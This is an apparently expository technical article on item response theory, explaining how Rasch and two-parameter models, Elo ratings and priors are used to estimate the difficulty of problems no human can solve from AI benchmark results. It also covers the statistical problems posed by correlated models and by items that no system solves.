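# Estimating the difficulty of problems no human can solve from the successes and failures of AI systems

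## How a latent-trait scale turns successes and failures into difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and test questions on one numerical scale. Using only a record of who answered which questions correctly, a statistician estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. Together, these two numbers give the chance that the test-taker answers the question correctly. Psychologists call ability a latent trait because it can't be observed directly. They built these models for school and aptitude tests, and AI researchers have since adopted them, which calls for broader terms than "test-taker" and "question". A solver is anything that attempts problems: a person, an AI model, or a model with a given set of tools and a given effort setting. An item is one problem that a solver either gets right or does not, though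 some indices treat a whole benchmark as a single item.

AI researchers want such a scale because they train systems on problems whose answers people can check, and they would like to know whether the skill carries over to problems that people cannot check. To find out, they have to say how much harder the second kind of problem is. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that difficulty depends on who is attempting the problem. Most existing methods rely on human measures, such as school grade and expert ratings, or on rough signs, such as the length of the question. Kordi and colleagues instead fitted an IRT model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, partly because language models fail at some things that people find easy, such as counting.

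Human success rates also can't calibrate the difficulty of problems that no human solves. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, gives each problem a rating after the contest. A contestant with rating d has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated d during the contest, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a study of AI models on such problems. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) explains that these ratings are calibrated on the whole community of human participants. If every contestant fails, the problem might be slightly beyond the best of them or far beyond. Results from AI systems that solve it some of the time could be used to distinguish these cases. People even find it increasingly hard to write problems that separate the strongest models, which is why Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 AI models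 write mathematics problems for one another.

### From odds to the Rasch model

The models use odds rather than percentages. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3 (three successes for each failure) and a 10% chance gives odds of 1/9.

Suppose that one solver's odds are three times another's on some item. The simplest assumption is that they are three times the other's on every item, easy or hard. That assumption is enough to produce the model. Pick any solver as a reference and write its odds on an item as 1/B, so that B is large for hard items. For every other solver, write A for the ratio of its odds to the reference solver's. By assumption A does not change from item to item, so the solver's odds on an item are A/B. Take natural logarithms, with θ = ln A for the solver's ability and b = ln B for the item's difficulty:

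ln(odds of success) = θ − b

Turned back into a probability, this becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Psychometricians also call it the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL. Its unit is the logit, one unit of log-odds. The S-shaped logistic curve in the last equation is the link function, which turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. A solver has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one logit higher, 95% when it is three logits higher, and about 5% when it is three logits lower.

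Rasch's followers call the property behind the derivation specific objectivity. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the model to a test for students, says this property requires that a comparison between two students not depend on the items they took, and that a comparison between two items not depend on the students who took them. This matters for items too hard for people, because if comparisons between items are independent of the solvers, then the difference in difficulty between two items estimated from AI systems' results also holds for people, including people who would almost never solve either. The equation guarantees this within the model, but it cannot guarantee that people and AI systems in fact find the same things hard.

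### A worked example

A hypothetical example with three solvers and three items is enough to show the arithmetic. Each solver attempts each item 100 times, which an AI system can do but a person cannot, because someone who has solved a problem once cannot start afresh. The numbers of successes are as follows.

| Solver | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Q | 75 | 50 | 25 |
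| R | 90 | 75 | 50 |

Solver P has odds of 1, 1/3 and 1/9 on the three items, Q has 3, 1 and 1/3, and R has 9, 3 and 1. Each step down a column multiplies the odds by three and each step to the right divides them by three, so the Rasch model fits exactly, and every step changes the log-odds by ln 3, or 1.1 logits. If we set P's ability θ to 0, item 1 has difficulty b = 0, because P has an even chance on it. Item 2 and solver Q are then at 1.1, and item 3 and solver R are at 2.2. The gap between items 2 and 3 is 1.1 logits for all three solvers, although in percentages it is 15 points for P and 25 for Q. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers usually search for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole record most probable.

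Suppose only R has attempted a fourth item, with 10 successes in 100 attempts. R's odds of success are 1/9, so item 4 lies 2.2 logits above R, at about 4.4. The model also gives P odds of 1/81, or a chance of about 1.2%. If P were the best human expert, a difficulty estimate could extend beyond the human range in this way. R's attempts determine the item's position, but the 1.2% is inferred from the equation because P has not attempted the item.

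### Discrimination

The Rasch model gives every item a curve of the same steepness. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) relaxes this with a discrimination a for each item:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The higher an item's discrimination a, the faster the chance of success climbs as ability rises past b. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the 2PL to the results of 102 language models and found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels. A wrong label is one reason stronger solvers might do hardly any better than weak ones.

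In the 2PL, b is still the ability at which a solver has an even chance of success, and ranking items by b orders them only by that ability. An item with a higher b can be easier for some solvers. Take an item X with a = 2 and b = 1, and an item Y with a = 0.5 and b = 0. A solver at θ = 0 succeeds on X 12% of the time and on Y 50% of the time, while a solver at θ = 2 succeeds on them 88% and 73% of the time. The two curves cross at θ = 1.33, so X is harder for solvers below that ability and Y is harder for solvers above it. Rasch curves never cross, so in that model the order of the items is the same for every solver.

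### The item as an opponent

Chess ratings use the same equation. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a model in which every player has a positive strength π, and player i beats player j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians now call it the Bradley–Terry model (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The odds that i beats j are π_i / π_j, so the log-odds are log π_i − log π_j. The Rasch model is the same model with an item in place of player j, where a correct answer counts as a win for the solver and a wrong answer as a win for the item.

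Hamilton and colleagues also connect the two models in a second way. When two candidates take the same test and exactly one passes, the odds that it was candidate i depend only on the two abilities, because the test's difficulty cancels out. In the worked example, Q succeeds where P fails three times as often as the reverse, both on item 1 (0.75 × 0.50 against 0.50 × 0.25) and on item 3 (0.25 × 0.90 against 0.10 × 0.75).

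The Elo system, which the physics professor and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, differs in its unit. In its usual form the chance that a player with rating R₁ beats a player with rating R₂ is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Since 10^x equals e^(x ln 10), one logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Items 1 and 2 in the example are 191 points apart. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) uses the same conversion to get from the chess formula to the Rasch equation. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) applies the chess formula to an AI system, using a problem's Codeforces rating as the opponent's rating. The conversion assumes that all items have equal discrimination. On a 2PL item with discrimination a, one unit of ability corresponds to 174 × a points.

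The chess website Lichess applies the same idea to puzzles. Its *New Puzzles are here!* describes every attempt at a puzzle as a "game" between the player and the puzzle, in which the winner takes rating points from the loser, and warns that a new puzzle's rating is volatile until enough people have tried it. Lichess' system, like Elo's, adjusts ratings as results come in, whereas an IRT analysis usually fits all abilities and difficulties to the whole record at once. Xu and colleagues do the latter, then multiply the fitted values by 400/ln 10 and publish them as ratings.

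### What the data leave open

The Rasch equation contains only the difference between θ and b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the worked example leaves each predicted chance unchanged. The data fit both versions equally well, so the analyst has to choose a zero. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which runs a tournament among artifacts that AI models build, sets the average rating at 1000. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models from head-to-head comparisons, puts the zero of its logit scale at 1500. Xu and colleagues fix the rating of one model, Grok-4.1-fast-high, at 1500 and rate the others relative to it. A 1700 on one of these scales can't be compared with a 1700 on another until somebody links the scales through shared solvers or items.

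The 2PL scale can also be stretched, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. In the example, R at 2.2 has a 75% chance on item 2 at 1.1 when a = 1, and the same chance when R is at 4.4, item 2 is at 2.2 and a = 0.5. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) sets out the algebra of both the shift and the stretch. The Rasch scale cannot be stretched, but only because the model fixes every discrimination at 1.

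Analysts typically set the scale's zero point and unit by giving ability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, according to *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field. Choi (2026) argues in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* that θ = 0 then marks a position relative to the other people in the sample and doesn't show what anyone can do. With AI systems, the sample is whichever models someone happened to run. Adding a batch of weak models widens the spread of ability, which makes the unit larger. Choi instead defines both ends of the scale by the tasks, with 0 as the level at which a solver would fail everything in a defined domain and 1 as the level at which it would succeed at everything. The top end was hard to estimate. In Choi's reanalysis of law-school admission test data, people with perfect scores were placed at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending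 on the estimation method.

The type of scale determines which arithmetic on its numbers is meaningful, and Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval*, gives a familiar example of each type. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful, as with survey answers that run from "strongly agree" to "neutral". On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a natural zero, as length does, so one thing can be twice another. Logits and Elo ratings are not ratio scales, so a problem rated 3000 is not twice as hard as one rated 1500. Whether they are interval scales is disputed, because any order-preserving change to the scale fits the data just as well if the shape of the curve changes to match.

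### What "no human can solve" means

"Problems no human can solve" can mean several things. Sometimes it means that no human solution is on record, which depends on who has tried; a neglected problem can stay open for decades and then turn out to be easy. Sometimes it means that nobody succeeded within a time limit. Codeforces ratings, for example, are based on success during a contest, and a contestant who failed then might well succeed over a weekend. The strictest meaning is that even the best experts have almost no chance of solving the problem.

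The human ceiling is the difficulty above which no person, however expert, has a practical chance of success under stated conditions, such as a time limit and a set of permitted tools. A problem that no human has solved may lie well below it. A practical chance must be defined by a number, because the logistic curve never reaches zero. With a threshold of 1 in 100, the Rasch model puts the ceiling 4.6 logits, or about 800 Elo points, above the ability of the best expert. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 raises the ceiling by another 400 points.

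The definition's reference to the best expert also matters, because an AI system can outscore an average team of experts and still be far below the best one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites an early result on part of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, where the AI model o4-mini scored about 22% and the average team of human mathematicians scored about 19%.

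There are three questions to ask about the difficulty of an item above the ceiling. The first is whether an estimate exists, because a solver that never succeeds has odds of zero, and zero has no finite logarithm. The benchmark that Arkoudas and Batzoglou analyse with the 2PL includes tasks that no model could solve when they wrote. The second is whether any estimate is based on the successes of many systems, the successes of one, or a prediction from the text of the problem. The third is whether a difference of two logits at the top of the scale means the same thing as a difference of two logits among problems that people solve every day.

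## Fitting the scale to a population of AI systems

An item's estimated difficulty depends on which solvers attempted it. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) credit Lalor, Wu and Yu with bringing IRT to the evaluation of language systems in 2016. Lalor, Wu and Yu calibrated their items on the answers of paid crowd workers. In 2019 Lalor and colleagues replaced the workers with an "artificial crowd" of neural networks, which they made stronger or weaker by varying the amount of training data and the share of wrong labels in it. Researchers now seldom need to build such a crowd, because public leaderboards provide results for thousands of models.

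### Choosing the solvers and running them

Some researchers use as many open models from a leaderboard as they can get. Kordi and colleagues used 4,000. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Other researchers run a few dozen of the strongest systems, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou did with 24.

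To cover a wide range of ability with few models, Sun and colleagues divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, drew one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. These 12 open models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model attempted every item 32 times on four small sets of competition mathematics problems, eight times on the other mathematics sets, and four times on most of the rest. For four benchmarks of longer tasks that require tools, Sun and colleagues instead used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models, with one run per task.

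Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a benchmark of 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. In one, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead, and the solver has to notice that ZIP codes date from 1963. They tested 53 configurations, each a model at one thinking level, so the same model can appear several times. They ran most configurations five times. The strongest AI system has an ability of 1.63, and the item difficulties go up to about 14.9. Every configuration failed the items above 5. Patel and colleagues could still calculate difficulties for these items because they replaced a score of zero with 0.001 before taking log-odds.

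The choice of population can affect how well a single ability scale fits, as well as how precise the results are. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 of the models on one leaderboard, but +0.50 among all 4,576. A single ability scale therefore suits the full population much better than the subset. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that ability estimates do not automatically carry over from one population to another, so whether they do has to be checked.

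### The response matrix

Researchers collect the results in a response matrix, with a row for each item and a column for each solver. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or, after repeated runs, the share of runs that succeeded. Sun and colleagues screened each matrix before fitting a statistical model to it. They ranked the AI models by overall success rate and counted how often the weaker of two did better on an individual item. Under the Rasch model, this should happen only by chance. All 25 benchmarks stayed within the limit of 30% of comparisons, although a set of medical questions came close at 26%.

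Fitting the scale requires deciding how to count failed runs. In GIM, configurations returned nothing usable in up to 13% of attempts, often because a long chain of reasoning ran into a time or length limit. Patel and colleagues treat these attempts as missing rather than wrong. As a result, GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher ability at its highest thinking level than one level down (1.23 against 1.21), although its average score is slightly lower. Treating an attempt as missing makes sense when a server fails. But when a system runs out of time because the problem is hard, dropping the attempt removes a real failure and makes the item look easier. Patel and colleagues also found that systems use far more tokens on harder items, so the hardest items probably lose the most attempts this way.

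### Estimating abilities and difficulties

If u is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and P is the model's chance of success, the log of the matrix's probability, which the computer maximises, is

ln L = Σ [u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)]

with the sum running over all attempts. In the Rasch model, a small increase in an item's difficulty b changes ln L at the rate ΣP − Σu, which is the predicted number of successes on the item minus the observed number. The best value of b makes the two numbers equal.

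This becomes unstable when there are hundreds of items and only a few dozen solvers, because one lucky success can move an item a long way. Joint maximum a posteriori (MAP) fitting, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou used, estimates all the abilities and difficulties together but adds a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. A common choice is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It subtracts b²/2 from ln L for each item, and the condition for the best b in the Rasch model becomes

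b = predicted successes − observed successes

For an item at b = 3, the fitted model therefore predicts three more successes than the solvers achieved. That is a large difference for 24 attempts, though it would hardly matter among thousands. The prior stabilizes the fit by pulling the difficulty estimates of the hardest items down towards the average. Patel and colleagues get a similar effect by adding penalties to a least-squares fit.

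MAP gives a single best answer. To measure its uncertainty, Sun et al. and Hofmann et al. used Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a long random walk through possible sets of abilities and difficulties, visiting each set in proportion to its probability, and the spread of the visited values shows the uncertainty. Sun et al. used the bell-curve prior above for both abilities and difficulties, and found that more flexible priors gave nearly the same results. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so each benchmark has its own scale.

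Variational inference is faster. The analyst assumes a simple shape for the uncertainty, typically a separate bell curve for each ability and difficulty, and the computer adjusts the centre and width of each curve to match the exact answer as closely as possible. Separate curves ignore correlations between the errors in abilities and difficulties, so the method tends to understate uncertainty. Dhar and colleagues fitted the Rasch model with py-irt, a variational inference package, and the results agreed closely with MAP. They switched to MAP for models with more parameters because the prior overwhelmed the data in the variational fit.

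The number of solvers also limits which model the data can support. Sun and colleagues compared the Rasch model with the 2PL using a criterion that penalises each additional parameter, and the Rasch model scored better on 21 of 25 benchmarks. But the 2PL adds a parameter for every item, so with 12 solvers this result is weak evidence that all items have equal discrimination. With about 100 solvers, Dhar and colleagues found that the 2PL usually fitted better, and that a three-parameter model, which adds a chance of guessing correctly, fitted better still. The discrimination estimates were unstable, however. They compared the same mathematics questions in 11 languages, and the agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

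### Checking the fit

One check is to remove a solver and refit the scale. When Sun and colleagues removed each of their 12 models in turn, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. Patel and colleagues removed each reported configuration in turn and used the remaining ones to estimate its ability, which never changed by more than 0.063 logits. These results are reassuring about the middle of the scale but less so about the top, because a correlation across hundreds of items can stay high even when the estimated difficulties of the few hardest items change a lot.

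Another check looks for pairs of items that solvers pass or fail together more often than the model predicts. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that only about 1% of pairs exceeded a common threshold on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0.2% did on a set of school mathematics problems. Shared templates or topics probably explain most of these pairs. Checking for related solvers requires a separate test.

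### Why precision collapses above the best solver

When a weak system fails a very hard problem, we learn almost nothing, because it would have failed a moderately hard one too. Fisher information measures how much an attempt reveals. For a single attempt, ln L changes with b at the rate P − u, and the information is the variance of that rate. Since u is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, the variance is P(1 − P). The information from independent attempts adds up, so the standard error of an item's difficulty is approximately

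SE = 1 / √(Σ P(1 − P))

The table applies this formula to 100 solvers that attempt an item once each and all have the same ability.

| Solvers' distance below the item (logits) | Chance of success | Expected successes in 100 attempts | Standard error (logits) | Attempts needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 0.47 | 553 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.67 | 1.2 | 3,760 |
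| 7 | 0.09% | 0.09 | 3.3 | 27,500 |

When solvers are far below an item's difficulty, their probability of success P is close to e^(−d), where d is the distance in logits. Each additional logit therefore divides the information by about 2.7, so keeping the same precision takes about 2.7 times as many attempts. The last two standard errors are too small. At a distance of five logits, there is a 51% chance that all 100 solvers fail the item, in which case its difficulty has no finite estimate without a prior. The formula also treats the solvers' abilities as known exactly.

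Thousands of small models are therefore a poor substitute for a few strong ones. Four attempts by a system whose ability matches an item's difficulty give more information about that difficulty than 1,000 attempts by models seven logits below it. The best and worst AI systems reported in GIM are 3.3 logits apart. Under the Rasch model, an attempt by the best would be about 27 times as informative as an attempt by the worst on an item far above both.

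In the 2PL, the information is a²P(1 − P), which Hofmann and colleagues use to choose the most informative items for each model. It peaks at a²/4, where ability equals difficulty. A higher discrimination a raises the information near the peak but lowers it far away. For a model three logits below an item's difficulty, an attempt gives about a fifth as much information when a = 2 as when a = 1.

The error formula in GIM has no term for the distance between a solver's ability and an item's difficulty. Patel and colleagues convert partial-credit scores to log-odds and model them as a straight line in ability plus random noise, so every score counts as equally informative. That is reasonable as long as scores vary, but not where every system scores zero. The margin of about ±0.05 that they report for most abilities does not measure the precision of difficulty estimates above 5.

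### Related models are not independent test-takers

Adding up the information assumes that attempts are independent once we know the solver's ability and the item's difficulty, but many AI systems are closely related. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models that all derive from one checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B, through further training or by merging the weights of several models. If the original had a particular weakness, many of the models derived from it probably share it, and 143 failures could provide little more information than one.

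Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size puts a number on the loss. If n solvers have an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 solvers and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. The standard error in the first row of the table would rise from 0.2 to 0.66, and adding any number of equally correlated solvers could not bring it below 0.63.

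Repeated runs have a similar limit. If 12 systems each attempt an item at their own level 32 times, counting all 384 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.10 logits for the item's difficulty. But if each system also finds this item easier or harder than its ability implies, typically by one logit, that deviation is the same in all of the system's runs. The standard error then cannot fall below 1/√12, or 0.29, even with unlimited runs.

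Measured correlations are often far above 0.1. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and the 17 models were worth only about three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 349, on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked at random. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and architectures. That is a bad sign for the top of the scale, where nearly all the information comes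 from the most accurate models.

However, these figures overstate the problem for IRT. Two unrelated models will both fail hard items and both pass easy ones, and the fitted difficulties already account for that. Some wrong answers also tempt almost any solver. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) therefore measured the correlation that remained after fitting an IRT model. On two large leaderboards, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

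That doesn't necessarily mean the models are nearly independent, as a second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows. When they fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's systems alone, those systems looked almost uncorrelated. The correlation among them appeared as other companies' models were added. In a population of similar models, the fit treats a shared failure as a sign that the item is hard, and many items come out as either very easy or very hard. Only solvers that fail differently can reveal this mistake, so the check is weakest when the models are most alike.

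Whether this is an error depends on what the estimate is for. If every current model fails an item because of a shared blind spot, the item is hard for current models. The only mistake would be to assume that it is equally hard for people or for a system built differently.

Researchers could test for this by removing a whole family of models at a time. Sun and colleagues and Patel and colleagues removed only one model or configuration at a time, which leaves related models in the data. In GIM, the three strongest AI entries are GPT-5.4 Pro at three thinking levels, so removing one leaves the other two at the top of the scale.

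## Items that no system solves

A zero-solver item is an item that every solver in the data failed on every attempt. It has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty. In the Rasch model, the maximum-likelihood difficulty b makes the predicted number of successes equal the observed number, which is zero for these items. The logistic curve never reaches zero, so the predicted number is above zero for every finite b, and raising b always improves the fit.

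Suppose ten solvers, all with an ability θ of 2, each fail an item once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is

L(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − b))^10

The probability of ten failures is about 0.1% at b = 2, 28% at b = 4, 83% at b = 6 and 98% at b = 8. It can rise by only about 2 more percentage points above b = 8, so difficulties of 8 and 80 account for ten failures almost equally well.

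Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, give the equations that a finite solution must satisfy, and credit Fischer and Haberman with establishing in the 1970s exactly when one exists. An item that no system solves is the simplest case without a finite solution, but items with some successes can also prevent one. Suppose the strong systems in a population solve all the easy items, and the weak systems fail all the hard ones. Moving the strong systems and hard items up the scale together then improves some predictions and worsens none, so their distance from the weak systems and easy items has no finite estimate. This is true even if the strong systems solve some of the hard items. A population of frontier models and very small models, with nothing in between, could easily produce this pattern.

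Statisticians call this problem separation when it occurs in logistic regression. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, warn against fixing it by deleting the variable responsible, because that variable is often strongly related to the outcome. Similarly, deleting the items that no system solves would probably remove some of the hardest problems in the set.

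### The lower bound

Ten failures do rule out low difficulties. The 95% lower bound is the value of b at which ten failures in a row would have had a 5% chance, since they would have been even less likely on an easier item. Setting (1 − P)^10 = 0.05 gives a 26% chance of success, P, on each attempt. For solvers at θ = 2, the Rasch equation then puts b at 3.05. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of failures by solvers at the same θ.

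| Independent failures | Highest chance of success not ruled out | Lower bound on b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | −0.9 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.05 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 7.8 |

For large n, the highest chance of success is close to 3/n and the lower bound on difficulty is close to θ + ln(n/3), so ten times as many failures raise the bound by 2.3 logits. No number of failures gives an upper bound.

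Failures by weak solvers barely raise the bound. Adding 1,000 failures by solvers at θ = −5 to the original ten raises it only from 3.05 to about 3.2.

The bound also depends heavily on the solvers failing independently. If the ten solvers are closely related, and their failures provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the bound drops to 1.5, which is below the solvers' own ability. Failures across repeated runs of one system may not be independent either.

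### How a prior supplies the missing number

Published analyses nevertheless give zero-solver items finite difficulties, usually because the analyst has assumed a prior. Take a normal prior (a bell curve) for difficulty with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. After n failures by solvers of equal ability, the most probable b satisfies

b/σ² = nP

where P is the chance of success at that b. The table shows the result for the ten failures at θ = 2. The mean is the average over all values of b, weighted by their probability after the data.

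| Prior standard deviation | Most probable b | Mean of b | Chance of success for a solver at θ = 2, at the most probable b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 29% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5% |
| 10 | 7.0 | about 11 | 0.7% |

Every row uses the same data, but an analyst who picks a standard deviation of 1 reports an expected success rate of about 30% for these solvers, while one who picks 10 reports less than 1%.

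The narrowest of these priors, which is also the most common, gives an estimate that fits the data badly. It pulls the estimate down to b = 2.9, below the 95% lower bound of 3.05 that the failures alone give. At b = 2.9, ten failures in a row would have only a 3% chance.

The equation depends on n and σ² only through their product. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, an item that solvers at θ = 2 have failed 1,000 times has an estimated difficulty of 7.0. Ten failures give the same estimate if the standard deviation is 10. Under a fixed prior, one unsolved item can therefore rank far above another only because more systems have tried it.

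The estimate also depends on whether one reports the most probable value or the mean. Kordi and colleagues report means, which for wide priors lie well above the most probable values. For some priors the mean does not exist. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and statisticians have recommended it as a default because it shrinks large effects less than a normal curve does. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient has no finite mean when its variable alone separates the outcomes. A zero-solver item meets that condition if the solvers' abilities are known. The likelihood levels off near 1 as b grows, so it does not reduce the Cauchy tail, and the mean diverges. A simulation would still return an estimate, but it would vary widely from run to run. Ghosh and colleagues advise using priors with lighter tails, such as the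 normal. The mean is then finite, but its value still depends largely on the width of the prior.

Sun and colleagues also tried more flexible priors, which estimated the mean and spread of the difficulties, or of the abilities, from the data. But these priors still favoured small spreads, so their close agreement with the standard prior is weak evidence about unsolved items. Each benchmark is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and because the hardest item sets the upper end, any error in its difficulty affects the whole benchmark. For example, a benchmark might have its easiest item at −2, a second item at 1 and an unsolved item at the top. The second item is rescaled to 0.61 if the prior puts the unsolved item at 2.9, but to 0.33 if the prior puts it at 7.0, even though the second item's own record is the same in both cases.

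An analyst can make the same kind of choice without writing down a prior. On the GIM benchmark, Patel and colleagues replaced scores of zero with 0.001, which gives those scores log-odds of −6.9. Replacing them with 0.0001 would have given log-odds of −9.2.

### Corrections from educational testing

Test publishers faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because some pupils get every question wrong and some questions are too hard for a whole class. *TopicResponse* (2016), a study of measurement in online courses, notes that some Rasch programs delete an item with no correct answers, while others adjust its score by a small constant.

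Winsteps, a widely used Rasch program, drops items and people with zero or perfect scores, estimates everything else, and then restores the dropped ones with imputed values (Linacre, *Extreme scores*). Dropping some items can force the program to drop more. Suppose the best AI system solves every item except those that no system solves. Without the unsolved items, it has a perfect score, so the program drops it as well. Items that only this system had solved then have no successes left, so the program drops them too. If each solver succeeds on every item up to some level and on none above it, the program drops everything and reports that it cannot estimate the scale.

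To put an unsolved item back, Winsteps adds a fraction of a success to its score. The manual page for this setting, Winsteps' *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*, gives 0.3 as the default, 0.5 as the statistician Joseph Berkson's more conservative recommendation, and 0.167 as a value that some of John Tukey's work supports. It states that there is no correct value. For ten failures at θ = 2, b is 5.5 with a fraction of 0.3, 4.9 with 0.5, and 6.1 with 0.167.

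*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) describes eight methods. Five give a value directly for the ten-failure item. Several start from the nearest score with a finite estimate, which here is one success in ten, at b = 4.2.

| Method | Resulting b |
|---|---|
| Find the b at which ten failures would have had a 50% chance | 4.6 |
| Count the zero as half a success | 4.9 |
| Extend the curve through the estimates for three, two and one successes | 5.3 |
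| Add the squared standard error to the estimate for one success | 5.3 |
| Add 1.65 standard errors to the estimate for one success, so that the difference is just statistically significant | 5.9 |

The other three need the rest of the data. One adds an artificial success and an artificial failure to every record, so that no record is extreme. Another assumes that difficulties follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and places the unsolved items where they best fit that distribution. The last simulates new data from the whole set of estimates, re-estimates everything, and adjusts the extreme values until the distribution stays the same.

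Wright considers most of the differences between the methods too small to matter. As a rule of thumb, he suggests placing an extreme score at least one logit beyond the nearest estimable score, and says that anything more than 1.2 logits beyond it needs convincing justification. In the example, that puts the item between 5.2 and 5.4. The half-success method falls short of this range because it moves the item only about 0.7 logits. The Winsteps default of 0.3 is close to the upper end, because replacing one success with 0.3 changes the log-odds by about 1.2 when there are many attempts.

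### Is an unsolved item only slightly out of reach?

All eight methods assume that an item everyone fails is probably only slightly too hard for the people taking the test. Wright argues that nobody would have included the item without thinking it relevant to them. This is sensible for a school test. If nobody in a class can answer the last of a teacher's 20 questions, the teacher has probably misjudged its difficulty only slightly.

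Many AI benchmarks select questions that current models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of difficult questions, tested each question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, before contributors submitted it. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Because questions were selected this way, failure by every model does not show how far a question is beyond their abilities.

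This kind of screening can mislead in both directions. Some items pass by luck. Ten attempts by solvers at θ = 2 have about a 4% chance of all failing on an item at b = 3, so if contributors tried 1,000 such items, about 44 would pass the screen. A 95% lower bound of 3.05, calculated from the screening runs, would be wrong for all 44. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that models get a low but non-zero share of its questions right in later runs, partly because their answers vary from run to run. Wright's premise holds up quite well for items that pass by luck, and the bound can be corrected by discarding the screening attempts and counting only fresh ones.

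Other items pass the screen because they are far out of reach. A contributor who must supply the answer can only submit items whose answers people can find, which limits the items' difficulty for people but not for AI systems. Open research problems don't have even that limit. Neither the one-logit minimum nor the 1.2-logit maximum is justified for such items.

The premise is more plausible when questions are screened less strictly. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection of questions with unique, unguessable answers, and a question was acceptable if no more than three of five models answered it correctly. Since many acceptable questions were within the models' range, one that all five failed is more likely to be just beyond it. But the guidelines also asked contributors to write questions that few models, if any, could solve, so some could still be much harder.

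### The ridge in the two-parameter model

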